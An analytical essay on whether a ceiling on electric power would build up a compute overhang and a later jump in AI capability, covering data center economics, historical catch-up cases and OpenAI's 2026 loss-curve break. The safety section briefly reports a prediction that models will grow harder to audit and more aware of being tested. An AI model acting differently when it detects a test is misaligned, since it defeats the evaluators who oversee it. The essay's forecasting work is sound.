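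Budgets can limit demand well before that point. Fortune (2026) reports that Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in the first four months of the year and then capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month. Cheaper tokens let employees do more within a fixed budget.

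## How an overhang builds up and how large a jump it allows

Even if a power limit led developers to better algorithms, most of those algorithms wouldn't cause a jump when the limit ended, because developers would already have used them in models trained while power was scarce.

Released models always lag behind the newest methods. If a developer settles its training recipe six months before release and algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the model comes out without improvements worth a factor of about 1.7 in efficiency. But developers have the same backlog when power is plentiful, so it would not make the jump in capability at the end of a power ceiling more sudden.

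A limit on power can leave behind missing compute, chips with no power to run on, and methods that help only in training runs larger than the power supply allows. Missing compute is the difference between the compute a developer has and what it would have had without the limit. It causes a jump only if the developer can quickly buy the chips, house them and connect the power. Idle chips shorten the wait because their owner has already bought them. Developers can keep methods that need scale at no cost, provided that researchers notice them in small experiments.

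A fixed compute budget may also steer researchers away from improvements that work at large scale, which developers with growing compute already look for. A ceiling most favors methods that work well at the size a developer is stuck with, such as data filtering. Researchers who can't expect more compute might instead try more radical ideas, and one of these might work even better at scale. That seems possible but hard to count on, since developers would profit from finding such an idea even without a ceiling.

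### A three-year ceiling

In an example of how large the gap could become, a developer without a power ceiling increases its compute fourfold and its algorithmic efficiency threefold each year. With a ceiling, its compute grows only 1.4-fold a year, because growth comes from replacing its chips with more efficient ones. Its algorithmic efficiency might then grow fourfold a year if scarcity spurs research, or twofold if a lack of experiments slows it.

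| After three years | Compute | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute | Time behind the old path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | 64× | 27× | 1,730× | none |
| Ceiling, spurred research | 2.7× | 64× | 176× | 0.9 years |
| Ceiling, research as before | 2.7× | 27× | 74× | 1.3 years |
| Ceiling, starved research | 2.7× | 8× | 22× | 1.8 years |

The last column shows how long the old growth rate, twelvefold a year, would take to make up the difference. In every case this delay is shorter than the time the ceiling lasts, because algorithms keep improving while compute barely grows.

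Compute is short by a factor of about 23 (64 divided by 2.7). To make up the whole shortfall, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 8.6-fold a year, or about 630-fold over the three years. Even the spurred rate of fourfold a year is far too low. The starved row is probably more realistic, since small-scale studies suggest that efficiency grows about 1.9-fold a year when compute is constant.

The assumed fourfold growth in compute is realistic for the recent past. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI also finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At fivefold growth, the gap after three years would be a factor of 46.

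But even without a ceiling on power, OpenAI's compute could not have kept growing fourfold a year for much longer. With chips that improve 1.4-fold per watt each year, this growth needs 2.9 times as much power every year. OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, so it would need about 44 GW three years later and over 360 GW after five, which is three times the average draw of all American industry. Epoch AI concludes that once the leading labs have taken over most of the compute that others now use, fourfold growth would require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year. A ceiling would therefore cause only part of the shortfall from fourfold growth. If the developer's compute would have grown only 2.5-fold a year anyway, the ceiling leaves a less than sixfold gap in compute.

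In the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores, closing the gap with a 23-fold increase in compute would raise capability by about 0.53 units, close to what the best models had been gaining each year. If all the missing compute arrived at once, the jump would therefore be very roughly a year's progress.

A method whose advantage grows with compute would make the jump larger. The Transformer's lead over the older LSTM design roughly doubled with each tenfold increase in compute. If researchers found a method like that while power was limited, its gain would grow by a factor of about 2.6 when compute rose 23-fold, so effective compute would rise about 60-fold instead of 23-fold. But developers have rarely found methods this important, and Gundlach and colleagues credit just two methods with most of the progress they studied.

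The stronger claim is that a developer could end up ahead of where it would have been without the limit. In the example, this happens only if the limit spurred research. A roughly tenfold rise in compute would then bring the developer level with the old path, and any further rise would put it ahead. If all the missing compute arrived, the developer would have 2.4 times as much effective compute as on the old path, a lead of about four months. If the limit starved research, the developer would still be about six months behind with all of its compute restored.

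### Catching up or carrying on

The missing compute may not arrive once a lab is free to grow again. Stein-Perlman, writing for AI Impacts, compares two simplified pictures of what happens after a pause in training larger models. In the first, progress follows an underlying curve, and the lab returns to it as soon as the pause ends. In the second, progress resumes at its old rate, and the lab never recovers the lost time. Stein-Perlman thinks the truth is somewhere in the middle but doesn't know where.

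Catching up to the old compute trend requires much faster growth than resuming the old growth rate. Without a ceiling, the developer in the example would have 1,024 times its original compute after five years. To reach that level two years after the ceiling ends, it has to increase its compute 373-fold from 2.7 times the original, or about 19-fold a year. To resume its old growth rate, its compute only has to grow fourfold a year.

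| Growth in compute per year after the ceiling | Shortfall two years later | Time until the developer catches up |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 23× | never |
| 6× | 10× | 7.8 years |
| 8× | 5.8× | 4.5 years |
| 12× | 2.6× | 2.9 years |
| 19× | none | 2 years |

Better algorithms change these numbers less than one might expect. To catch up in effective compute within two years, the developer needs growth of about 12.5-fold a year if research sped up during the ceiling and then returns to its old pace, or about 35-fold a year if research slowed during the ceiling.

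The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Epoch AI estimates that it grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when the success of ChatGPT set off a surge of orders. One developer can grow faster than the industry for a while, but growing 19-fold a year for two years would be far outside the recent record. A developer that would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold a year would need to grow only about sixfold a year to catch up in two years, which was roughly the industry's growth rate in 2023.

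To gauge how much hardware alone can do, Stein-Perlman asks how much weaker than GPT-4 a model trained with the same compute in 2018 would have been. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, lacking five years of better methods would have cut the model's effective compute by a factor of 243. A developer emerging from a limit on power is in a better position because it has kept improving its methods, but it lacks practice at large scale. Stein-Perlman expects a run of 10²⁸ FLOP to go better if the lab did one of 10²⁷ a year earlier, though it is unclear by how much. A developer that jumps from 2.7 times its original compute to 64 times has skipped the intermediate runs, where it would have learned which problems appear as training scales up.

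Past AI progress also contributes to further progress. According to AI Impacts, better models bring in revenue and investment, attract researchers, speed up research and collect data from their users. A developer under a ceiling has less of all this when the ceiling ends. Stein-Perlman concludes that these feedback loops make a full catch-up even less realistic.

Revenue seems the most important of them. If the ceiling held the developer at 1 GW, filling a 23-fold gap would take about another 22 GW, which would cost about $190 billion a year at Epoch AI's estimate of $8.5 billion per gigawatt. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. The developer would have to raise several times that after three years of serving only a fraction of the customers it had hoped for. Investors might still provide the money if demand had built up, so the developer could plausibly grow somewhat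 faster than its old rate. But it would probably end up much closer to resuming that rate than to catching up.

### How fast new power becomes new compute

A company also needs somewhere to put the chips. In an interview reported in Chinese by 凤凰网's *亚马逊CEO：AI业务年化收入超250亿美元，砸2200亿美元仍无法满足需求* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company usually invests in data center buildings two years ahead but buys servers and network equipment only a few months ahead. If it turns out not to need a building yet, it doesn't buy the servers.

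This schedule allows a fast release if the buildings are finished. A company that had completed a campus and was waiting only for a transmission line or a court ruling could order servers a few months before the power came. Jassy also says that Amazon has sold nearly all of its 2027 capacity and much of its 2028 capacity, so it would have customers from the start. But a company that expected the power limit to last would have had little reason to build, and would need about two years once the limit was lifted.

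Epoch AI's records of recent campuses show how much computing capacity each site has once its buildings and power are available. Capacity is measured in H100 equivalents, which count each chip by its performance relative to NVIDIA's H100.

| Campus (user) | October 2025 | January 2026 | End of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene (OpenAI) | 130,000 | 250,000 | 510,000 |
| New Carlisle (Anthropic) | 300,000 | 470,000 | 690,000 |
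| Prometheus (Meta) | 92,000 | 410,000 | 760,000 |

A single campus can produce a jump because its capacity arrives in large steps as each building opens. Prometheus grew about eightfold in less than eight months, which is faster than the 19-fold a year that the developer in the example needs.

A large developer has many campuses, though, and they open at different times. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. When the Abilene campus doubled in spring 2026, it added about 260,000, or at most 15% of OpenAI's total. OpenAI's compute normally grows that much in about five weeks if it quadruples each year. The end of a power shortage at one campus would therefore barely change the developer's overall compute. A large jump would require power to return at many sites within the same few months. This could happen if a legal limit were lifted, but new substations and turbines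 come online one at a time.

Renting is the fastest way to grow, because the chips and the power are already connected. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of the Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had a million or more H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, so Colossus 1 alone increased its total by up to 30%. Anthropic would pay up to $15 billion a year for the two sites, more than it had spent on all its compute in 2025.

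How much compute a developer can rent depends on whose power is limited. Suppose the limit applies to only one developer, which starts with a tenth of the world's AI compute, roughly OpenAI's share at the end of 2025. If the world's total keeps tripling each year, as it did in 2025, the developer's share falls to 1% after three years. It would need about 24% to return to its previous growth path. Chips with power would be available elsewhere, but the developer would have to outbid the companies using them.

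If the ceiling applies to every developer, nobody has the chips to make up the shortfall. Few companies would have ordered chips they couldn't power, so chipmakers would have had little reason to expand, and a new advanced factory takes four to five years to build. A single developer that started with 1 GW would need another 22 GW of AI computing. That is about three quarters of the roughly 30 GW that Epoch AI estimates would be needed to power every AI chip sold by the end of 2025.

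### Chips waiting for power

The jump could come sooner if companies had already bought the chips and put them in storage, and there is good evidence that some have. TechRadar reports that in 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, spoke of "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". In the longer quotation in Wccftech, he first describes this as something that may happen to a company that can't build fast enough near power, then calls it "my problem today". Microsoft was short of "warm shells", which Techzine's *Satya Nadella* defines as empty data center buildings that already have power and water. In these remarks, Nadella didn't say how many chips were waiting or for how long.

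TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) gives more detailed evidence, summarizing a Business Insider report based on internal emails. Amazon expected to take about $5 billion of NVIDIA server racks in August 2026 and roughly $3 billion each month after that, although some of its American sites lacked the power to run them. It keeps racks in warehouses until those sites are ready. One team complained in the emails that there was no clear forecast for installing them all. A spokesperson defended storing finished racks as "best business practice".

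If Amazon installed none of these racks, the stockpile would be worth about $17 billion by the end of 2026, or 8% of the $220 billion Amazon expects to invest this year. The true figure is probably lower, since Amazon keeps opening sites. Some of the racks also don't add to the overall stockpile. Amazon used to take ownership of a rack only when it reached the data center, so suppliers may previously have held some of this stock.

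Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of these were running, and if it takes six months, about 12 million. Switching on the rest at once would have multiplied running AI compute by 1.25 to 1.7. That is small next to a 23-fold gap, and much of it is unrelated to power, because when sales grow this fast, even normal delivery and installation times leave a large share of all chips ever sold not yet running.

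However, the delays are Epoch AI's assumptions, based on CoreWeave, a cloud company that took about three months to install hardware in early 2025 and later cut that to weeks. Companies with less power available may take much longer. Zitron (2026) argues in *Where're All The AI Chips?* that the growth in NVIDIA's sales comes almost entirely from speculative purchases by companies that need years to install the chips. If that were right, the idle stock would be much larger than Epoch AI assumes.

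Zitron's evidence doesn't fully support this claim. It includes a Bloomberg report that only about 2 GW of Microsoft's 12 GW of data center capacity is centered on AI chips. That suggests Microsoft has less AI computing than its announcements implied, but the other 10 GW is mostly evidence of ordinary servers rather than warehouses full of AI chips. Epoch AI also reports that the price of renting AI chips rose about 30% in 2026. Running chips are clearly scarce, but that could reflect a shortage of power or a shortage of chips.

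Stored chips also lose value quickly. New chips do about 40% more computing per watt each year, so a chip stored for three years does about 36% as much per watt as a new one. The computing a dollar buys has also grown about 30% per year, so a company that waited three years to buy chips would get about 2.2 times as much for its money. According to Wccftech, Nadella did not want to buy too many chips of one generation.

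A company would therefore store chips only if it expected power soon. A large stockpile is most likely if the power ceiling is short, in which case there is little missing compute to make up, or if it lasts longer than companies expected. Companies that correctly foresaw three years without new power would have few unused new chips at the end.

Developers might have a lot of old chips in storage. To increase its compute 1.4-fold a year on fixed power, a developer has to keep replacing chips that still work. Suppose it replaces all of them every year and keeps the old ones. After three years, the stored chips could do about 1.6 times as much computing as those in use. Plugging them all in would raise its compute 2.6-fold but require four times as much power. This is an upper limit, because developers would more likely replace their chips gradually and sell the old ones to companies with power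 to spare.

### One larger training run

A developer's best model depends more on its largest training runs than on its total compute. The developer can enlarge a single run without new power by moving chips from other work.

Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research and development compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving customers, according to figures that Epoch AI collected. Serving customers took about 40% of the total. Denain and Wu put final training runs at 10% to 23% of research and development compute at the three developers they studied. A developer with Anthropic's split that used 10% would devote 6% of its total compute for the year to final runs. If it did this in one 100-day run, the run would take about 22% of its chips, leaving 38% for experiments and 40% for serving customers.

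| During the run | Share of chips for the run | Size of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Normal division | 22% | 1× |
| Half of the experiments stop | 41% | 1.9× |
| A quarter of customer service stops too | 51% | 2.3× |
| The run also lasts 150 days instead of 100 | 51% | 3.5× |

These are shares of spending rather than of calculations, and not every chip that serves customers is suited to training. Still, the developer could make one training run about as large as a year of normal growth would have allowed. To do so, it would give up experiments that might have led to better algorithms and turn away paying customers while demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). It couldn't do this again the next year, because it would have few chips left to move to training.

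Moving compute this way makes the later jump smaller. The ceiling would constrain the largest models less than total compute, so they would have less catching up to do once it was lifted. When more power became available, the developer would probably use much of it to restart experiments and win back customers.

A developer that had kept its normal division of compute could make a larger jump by giving all its new compute to one run. Suppose its power supply grew by half within a few months, with chips ready to use it, and the run lasted 100 days. The run would use chips equal to 72% of the old total instead of 22%, making it 3.3 times as large, while total compute grew only 1.5-fold. This seems the most realistic way for a modest amount of new power to produce a noticeably better model.

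A run 3.3 times as large is worth about four months of progress at recent rates, according to Ho and colleagues' formula. The model would also take at least 100 days to train, and the developer might have better uses for the chips than a larger run, as OpenAI apparently did when it trained GPT-5.

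## Whether sudden catch-up has happened before

Wars, laws and technical failures have held back many technologies, so history might show how often sudden catch-up follows. In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, looked for cases of this and found no good ones.

Heninger wanted to test the worry that a temporary ban on AI progress would be followed by a burst of catch-up growth. To count as an example, a technology had to follow a clear trend, stall, and then grow fast enough to return to the old trend line. Something outside the technology, such as a war or a regulation, had to cause the stall, and an important input that had kept improving during the stall had to drive the recovery.

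The search covered several hundred graphs. Many came from a Santa Fe Institute database with 135 entries, most of which track a product's average cost and the quantity produced. Others came from AI Impacts' own 21 case studies of whether technologies had progressed in sudden jumps. Heninger also tried to think of technologies that governments had banned and later fully allowed again.

| Technology | Why it stalled | What followed |
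|---|---|---|
| Land speed records | The Second World War | Two years of very fast progress from 1963, ending short of the old trend |
| Optical cables | The next design needed three changes at once | Fast growth back to the old trend |
| Particle accelerators | Existing designs reached their limits | Faster growth with new designs |
| Alcohol in the United States | Prohibition, 1920–1933 | Lower consumption than before the ban |

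Optical cables match the expected shape best, but the delay came from the technology itself, so Heninger didn't count them. Heninger could not find comparable data on the cost of alcohol from before and after the ban. Lower consumption suggests that drinks did not suddenly become much cheaper, though Americans may also have lost the habit of drinking.

Land speed records came closest to an example of sudden catch-up. Progress stopped in 1939, when industry turned to the war, and barely resumed until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 entered service. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and more records quickly followed until progress stalled again. Few people invested much money in these cars. Heninger thinks that if the technology had mattered more, someone might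 have built a jet car earlier and the recovery would have been smoother.

American cars after the oil shocks are another possible precedent, but they took 26 years to turn more efficient engines into twice the horsepower.

### Navies between the wars

After Heninger published the search, a reader suggested the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s as an example. The great powers agreed in 1922 to limit their warships, and the agreement collapsed in 1936. The 1922 treaty is a closer parallel to a power ceiling than most examples because it limited a quantity, ship tonnage.

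The naval treaty offers reasonable support for the first half of the claim, that scarcity leads to more efficient designs. American designers found ways to get more performance out of each ton. But Britain used a loophole, Italy understated the weight of its ships, and Japan eventually left the treaty. An AI developer under a legal limit on power would have similar choices.

Whether navies caught up suddenly after the treaty years is harder to judge. Heninger found figures for the total tonnage of many navies from 1865 to 2011. The US navy, and possibly the Italian one, seemed to surge after the treaty years, but those of the other great powers did not. In these figures, US tonnage grew from about 2 million in 1940 to more than 11 million in 1945.

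A naval history blogger then persuaded Heninger not to trust the data. The figures mix warships with supply vessels and active ships with reserves, and some seem to be wrong by a factor of ten. Even good data would be hard to interpret, because the size of a navy depends mostly on how much a country wants to spend on it, and from 1941 the United States was at war.

Aircraft support the comparison better than ship tonnage does. They kept improving while the 1922 naval treaty limited ships, so the carriers that the United States built during World War II could use far better planes than those of 1922. This resembles an overhang, with better aircraft in the role of better algorithms. But the war also brought money and urgency, and we can't tell how fast the navy would have grown in a war without the earlier treaty.

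### How much a failed search shows

Most of the several hundred graphs show no pause with an outside cause, so they can't show what happens after one. The relevant cases seem to be land speed records, alcohol and perhaps navies. Even if full catch-up followed half of all such pauses, there would be a one-in-eight chance of seeing none in three cases. The data would also miss some jumps, because annual figures for cost and output don't show whether a product's best performance rose sharply within a few months.

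The search does show that the whole sequence is rare, but Heninger's proposed reasons are more useful for judging a power ceiling than the number of cases. One reason is that temporary bans tend to last. When a ban is due to expire, the coalition that won it still exists, while the industry that opposed it has less money and influence. When a ban ends, stricter rules often replace it. In 1974 the National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The halt ended after a conference in 1975, but scientists have worked under tighter rules ever since. A moratorium on data centers could likewise be extended or replaced by stricter rules, whereas a shortage of electrical transformers would end once enough of them were delivered.

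Heninger also argues that a ban destroys hype, so investors move their money elsewhere and students choose other careers. A physical shortage of power would have much less of this effect, because customers would still be competing for the limited supply of AI. In this respect, a developer waiting for a substation is better placed to catch up than an industry that a government has shut down.

The last reason applies more directly. Catch-up requires the input to keep improving during the pause, and it may stop improving if the stalled industry is an important customer. Jet engines improved whatever happened to racing cars, but AI developers buy a large share of the world's advanced chips, so limiting those developers would hold back chipmakers too.

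Heninger uses nuclear power to show how unusual it is to expect full catch-up. American reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s until, in Heninger's account, stricter safety rules reversed the trend. Advocates of nuclear power say that lighter rules could cut costs by a factor of ten, back to the level of the 1960s. Extending the old trend to 2023 would imply a roughly millionfold drop, which advocates do not claim. Heninger concedes that the trend would probably not have lasted that long, so the example is mainly evidence of what people expect. It is still a fair warning against extending the trend from before a constraint and assuming that all the missed progress could be recovered once the constraint is lifted.

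### New chess programs on old computers

Chess gives a rough measure of how much more existing hardware can do with better software. In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In the LessWrong post *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) estimated how well a much newer program, Stockfish 8, would play at the speed of older machines, and found that an ordinary desktop computer from 1994 would have been enough to match Deep Blue. Hippke estimated that the better software was equivalent to about a 100-fold increase in computing power, or ten years of hardware progress.

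So the computers of 1994 could have played far better chess with later software. But that software took about two decades to develop, and a 100-fold gain over 20 years is only about 26% a year. Even the low estimates for language models are much higher, at around 90% a year.

Programmers in 1994 also could not have written Stockfish just by trying harder. Its developers test proposed changes by having versions of the program play thousands of games against each other, on computers that nobody had in 1994. Stockfish therefore runs well on old hardware partly because it was developed on new hardware. Hippke also found that chess programs based on neural networks lose more of their strength on slow machines than traditional ones do, so their method also needs scale.

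### OpenAI's stalled pre-training

The closest case in AI is much more recent. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which records how well the company's base models, which have only been pre-trained, predict text. Pachocki wants the measure to inform shared safety standards and acknowledges that publishing it shows competitors where OpenAI stands.

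The measure is log-perplexity, which is the same as the loss in a scaling law. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given "I really like", the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If "chocolate" gets 50%, its score is −ln(0.5), or 0.69, and if it gets 90%, its score is 0.11. Log-perplexity is the average of these scores over all the tokens in a test text, so lower is better. OpenAI's test text was a fixed sample of its own code that it kept out of training.

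Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the record for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5. They fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. If a model typically gave the correct token a probability of 50%, a year of progress would raise that to 51% at the old rate and 58% at the new one.

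Log-perplexity on the fitted lines fell by about 0.07 in the three and a quarter years between the end of 2022 and the break, and by about 0.12 in the nine months after it. Scaling laws make this acceleration more surprising, because in the usual formula each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. Steady growth in compute should therefore produce a slowing decline.

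*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the same pattern model by model. GPT-5.2 was little better at predicting text than GPT-4 had been almost three years earlier. GPT-4.5 did better than models released around the same time because it was larger. Steady improvement began with GPT-5.3, and GPT-6.2 Astra predicts text much better than GPT-5.3 did.

The size of the break is uncertain. Thirteen models are few for fitting two lines and a breakpoint. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, reports that METR now puts the acceleration at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. Mowshowitz mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the test sample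 was small.

The chart may also not correct for a change OpenAI made between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how it splits text into tokens. The newer method produces fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. Without a correction, GPT-4o and its successors would look worse than they were, and progress before 2026 would look slower. That would exaggerate the break, but it could not explain the improvement since February unless OpenAI changed its tokens again.

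### Why the loss began to fall faster

The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, interprets the break as an overhang. By this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for about two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its supply of chips kept growing. Once it had solved the scaling problem, OpenAI applied two years of ordinary research at once and then trained several progressively larger models on computing power it already had.

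The timing fits the overhang explanation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw estimates that another five or six months separated Spud from the pre-training behind GPT-6.2 Astra, long enough for a major training run of three to four months. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of an earlier model in the series, also describes that model as combining years of research with big bets on pre-training and other methods, though a company has its own reasons to describe a product that way. gw considers an overhang the leading explanation but does not claim to have proved it.

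More compute could explain some of the drop without any stored research. Brockman said in an interview that Astra was OpenAI's first model trained on more than 100,000 chips (summarized by 卜 in *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛”*). If these were Blackwell chips that ran for 100 days at 40% utilization, they performed about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about nine times the roughly 10²⁶ FLOP used to train other recent frontier models. But the loss had started falling faster several models before Astra, so the size of Astra's training run can explain only the later part of the decline.

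This explanation also overlaps with gw's. A developer that trains a much larger model because it has bought more chips is just scaling. If it had the chips earlier but couldn't make good use of them, the same training run uses up an overhang. Outsiders can't tell which happened because they don't know how many chips OpenAI could have used for pre-training in 2024 and 2025.

A third possibility is that AI systems have started to speed up the research themselves. Unlike stored improvements, which run out, an acceleration driven by AI could continue or grow. The timing makes this somewhat less likely to be the main cause. If Spud took two years of work, much of it was done in 2024 and 2025, when AI systems were far less useful to researchers. Pachocki also places the big effect in the future. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki thinks a burst of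 breakthroughs in training algorithms, with AI contributing to them, could come as early as 2027.

Finally, OpenAI may have changed its training data. Patel and Han found in small experiments that better data had contributed more to pre-training progress than better models had. OpenAI's test text consists only of code, so a model trained on more code, or on code more like OpenAI's, would score better without becoming more capable at everything else. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix as the kind of unglamorous decision that still produces gains. Patel and Han also cite the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who points out that automated researchers could test many such changes in data by trial and error, so better data and AI-assisted research could be the same explanation.

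### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's loss curve provides a rough comparison. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, published it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* two weeks after OpenAI published its own. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that the curve starts with Claude 1 in 2023 and ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, the last of which has a much lower loss.

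Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was nearly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. The companies used different test texts, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

The comparison still favors a mixture of causes. If OpenAI's break were only a recovery from its own stall, Anthropic's curve should show no acceleration. If a shared cause, such as AI-assisted research, explained both breaks entirely, they should look more alike. A modest acceleration at both companies, plus a recovery at OpenAI, would produce roughly what the curves show. This is more a guess than a result, because the comparison covers only two companies and so few recent models.

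The size of training runs seems to matter less at Anthropic. According to 机器之心, the company's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. These include models that advanced the frontier. Anthropic's progress this year must therefore owe a good deal to better methods or data.

### Capability did not jump with the loss

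The claim about power ceilings predicts a jump in AI capability, and lower loss is only one contributor to capability. Two indices that combine many tests, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's MCI, show no break in early 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss.

Capability had already risen without a matching fall in loss. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pre-training loss, but Lorica gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan reports that large-scale reinforcement learning at Anthropic also greatly raised capability and hardly changed the loss. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

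In December, METR proposed an explanation in a research note that it describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. During the stall, OpenAI's models improved mainly in how much they gained from extra tokens, and the balance may since have shifted toward better text prediction. The indices measure models that are allowed to use many tokens, so they reflect both kinds of progress and can rise steadily while the mix changes.

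An older result from Epoch AI is consistent with this. Epoch AI looked for the 2024 acceleration in four measures of capability and found no sign of it in the one based on WeirdML, a test that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Progress that depended on longer reasoning and tool use would show up less in such a test.

The indices might also have missed a real break. In METR's capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Both indices also depend on released models, and new pre-training can take a while to show its full value in products. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's unreleased November model scored much higher on overall capability than the company's best public model.

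The trend in capability may also have a simpler explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the LessWrong writer nostalgebraist separates the ECI scores by company. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Neither company sped up twice, so nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's acceleration came from the same change to reinforcement learning a year later, and doubts that AI-assisted research caused it. Anthropic has since caught up with OpenAI by improving somewhat faster, without suddenly jumping to the level it would have reached with an earlier start.

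If gw is right about the loss, OpenAI had an overhang in pre-training and realized the gains within months, but its customers saw capability rise at about the usual pace. While pre-training was stuck, OpenAI had improved its models through reinforcement learning and longer answers. Developers short of power would try to do the same, though these methods also use a lot of electricity.

### A failure to scale compared with a shortage of power

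OpenAI's delay came from technical trouble, which makes it more like the optical cables than the land speed records. The sequence might be quite different under a power ceiling. OpenAI reports that its computing capacity roughly tripled each year in 2024 and 2025. Its researchers could therefore run more and more experiments, and the chips were already connected when the company learned to use them for larger runs. A developer short of power could run fewer experiments and, unless it had been storing chips, would have no spare computing capacity to use when the delay ended.

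The episode also doesn't test whether scarcity produces better algorithms, because OpenAI was not short of compute. It is mainly relevant to how suddenly capability could jump after a power limit is lifted. If the overhang reading is correct, a large developer needs only about half a year to combine accumulated methods with available chips and build much better base models. Getting the power and hardware would then be the slowest part of recovering from a power limit.

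The next year of data may help to separate the explanations. On METR's fitted lines, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.19 between the end of 2022 and November 2026, an average of 0.047 a year. If the fast decline is only catch-up from a stall, it should soon slow from 0.156 a year to something near that average, as OpenAI runs out of stored improvements. A decline that stays fast would suggest AI-assisted research or rapidly growing training runs. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would show how much of the drop came from larger runs. That chart would not distinguish methods that OpenAI had saved up from methods that AI systems had just helped to find. If Pachocki's burst of AI-assisted breakthroughs comes in 2027, it could begin just as the stored improvements run out, and the two causes would then be hard to tell apart on the curve.

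## What overhang means for safety and for limits on AI

A jump in capability could be more dangerous than the same progress spread over several years. Safety researchers study models to learn how they can go wrong, and a jump would leave less time for this at each level of capability. Their existing tests would be suited to weaker models, and governments might see fewer small accidents before a serious one.

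The time available may already be short. Pachocki expects transformative new capabilities as log-perplexity on OpenAI's test reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70, and thinks developers may not be testing for them today. He also predicts that models will become harder to audit and more aware of being tested (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*). OpenAI's models would have needed about 11 months to cross that range at their 2022 to 2025 pace, but would need about seven weeks at the pace that Cotra and Denain measured since February.

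OpenAI used overhang as an argument for starting early. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), it wrote that many of its staff thought the safest course was for artificial general intelligence (AI roughly as capable as people) to arrive soon and then improve slowly. They reasoned that an early arrival would leave less of a compute overhang, and that slow improvement would give people time to learn from experience how to solve safety problems.

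The AI researcher Nora Belrose made a fuller argument in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, had nothing like a general AI system to study. Belrose thought their mostly theoretical work achieved little, and expected a pause to bring back those conditions. Belrose also expected capabilities to rise rapidly once the pause ended, when researchers would be least prepared.

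The first part of Belrose's argument applies less to a limit on electric power than to a ban on training. Developers short of power would still release better models, but more slowly, so safety researchers would still have new models to study.

### Delay also buys time

In the earlier example of a three-year power ceiling, with algorithmic research continuing at its normal pace, effective compute grew 74-fold. Without the ceiling, that growth would have taken about 21 months, so safety researchers gained 15 months with the weaker models. If the missing compute, a factor of 23, then arrived within six months instead of the usual 15, they would lose about nine months with the stronger models.

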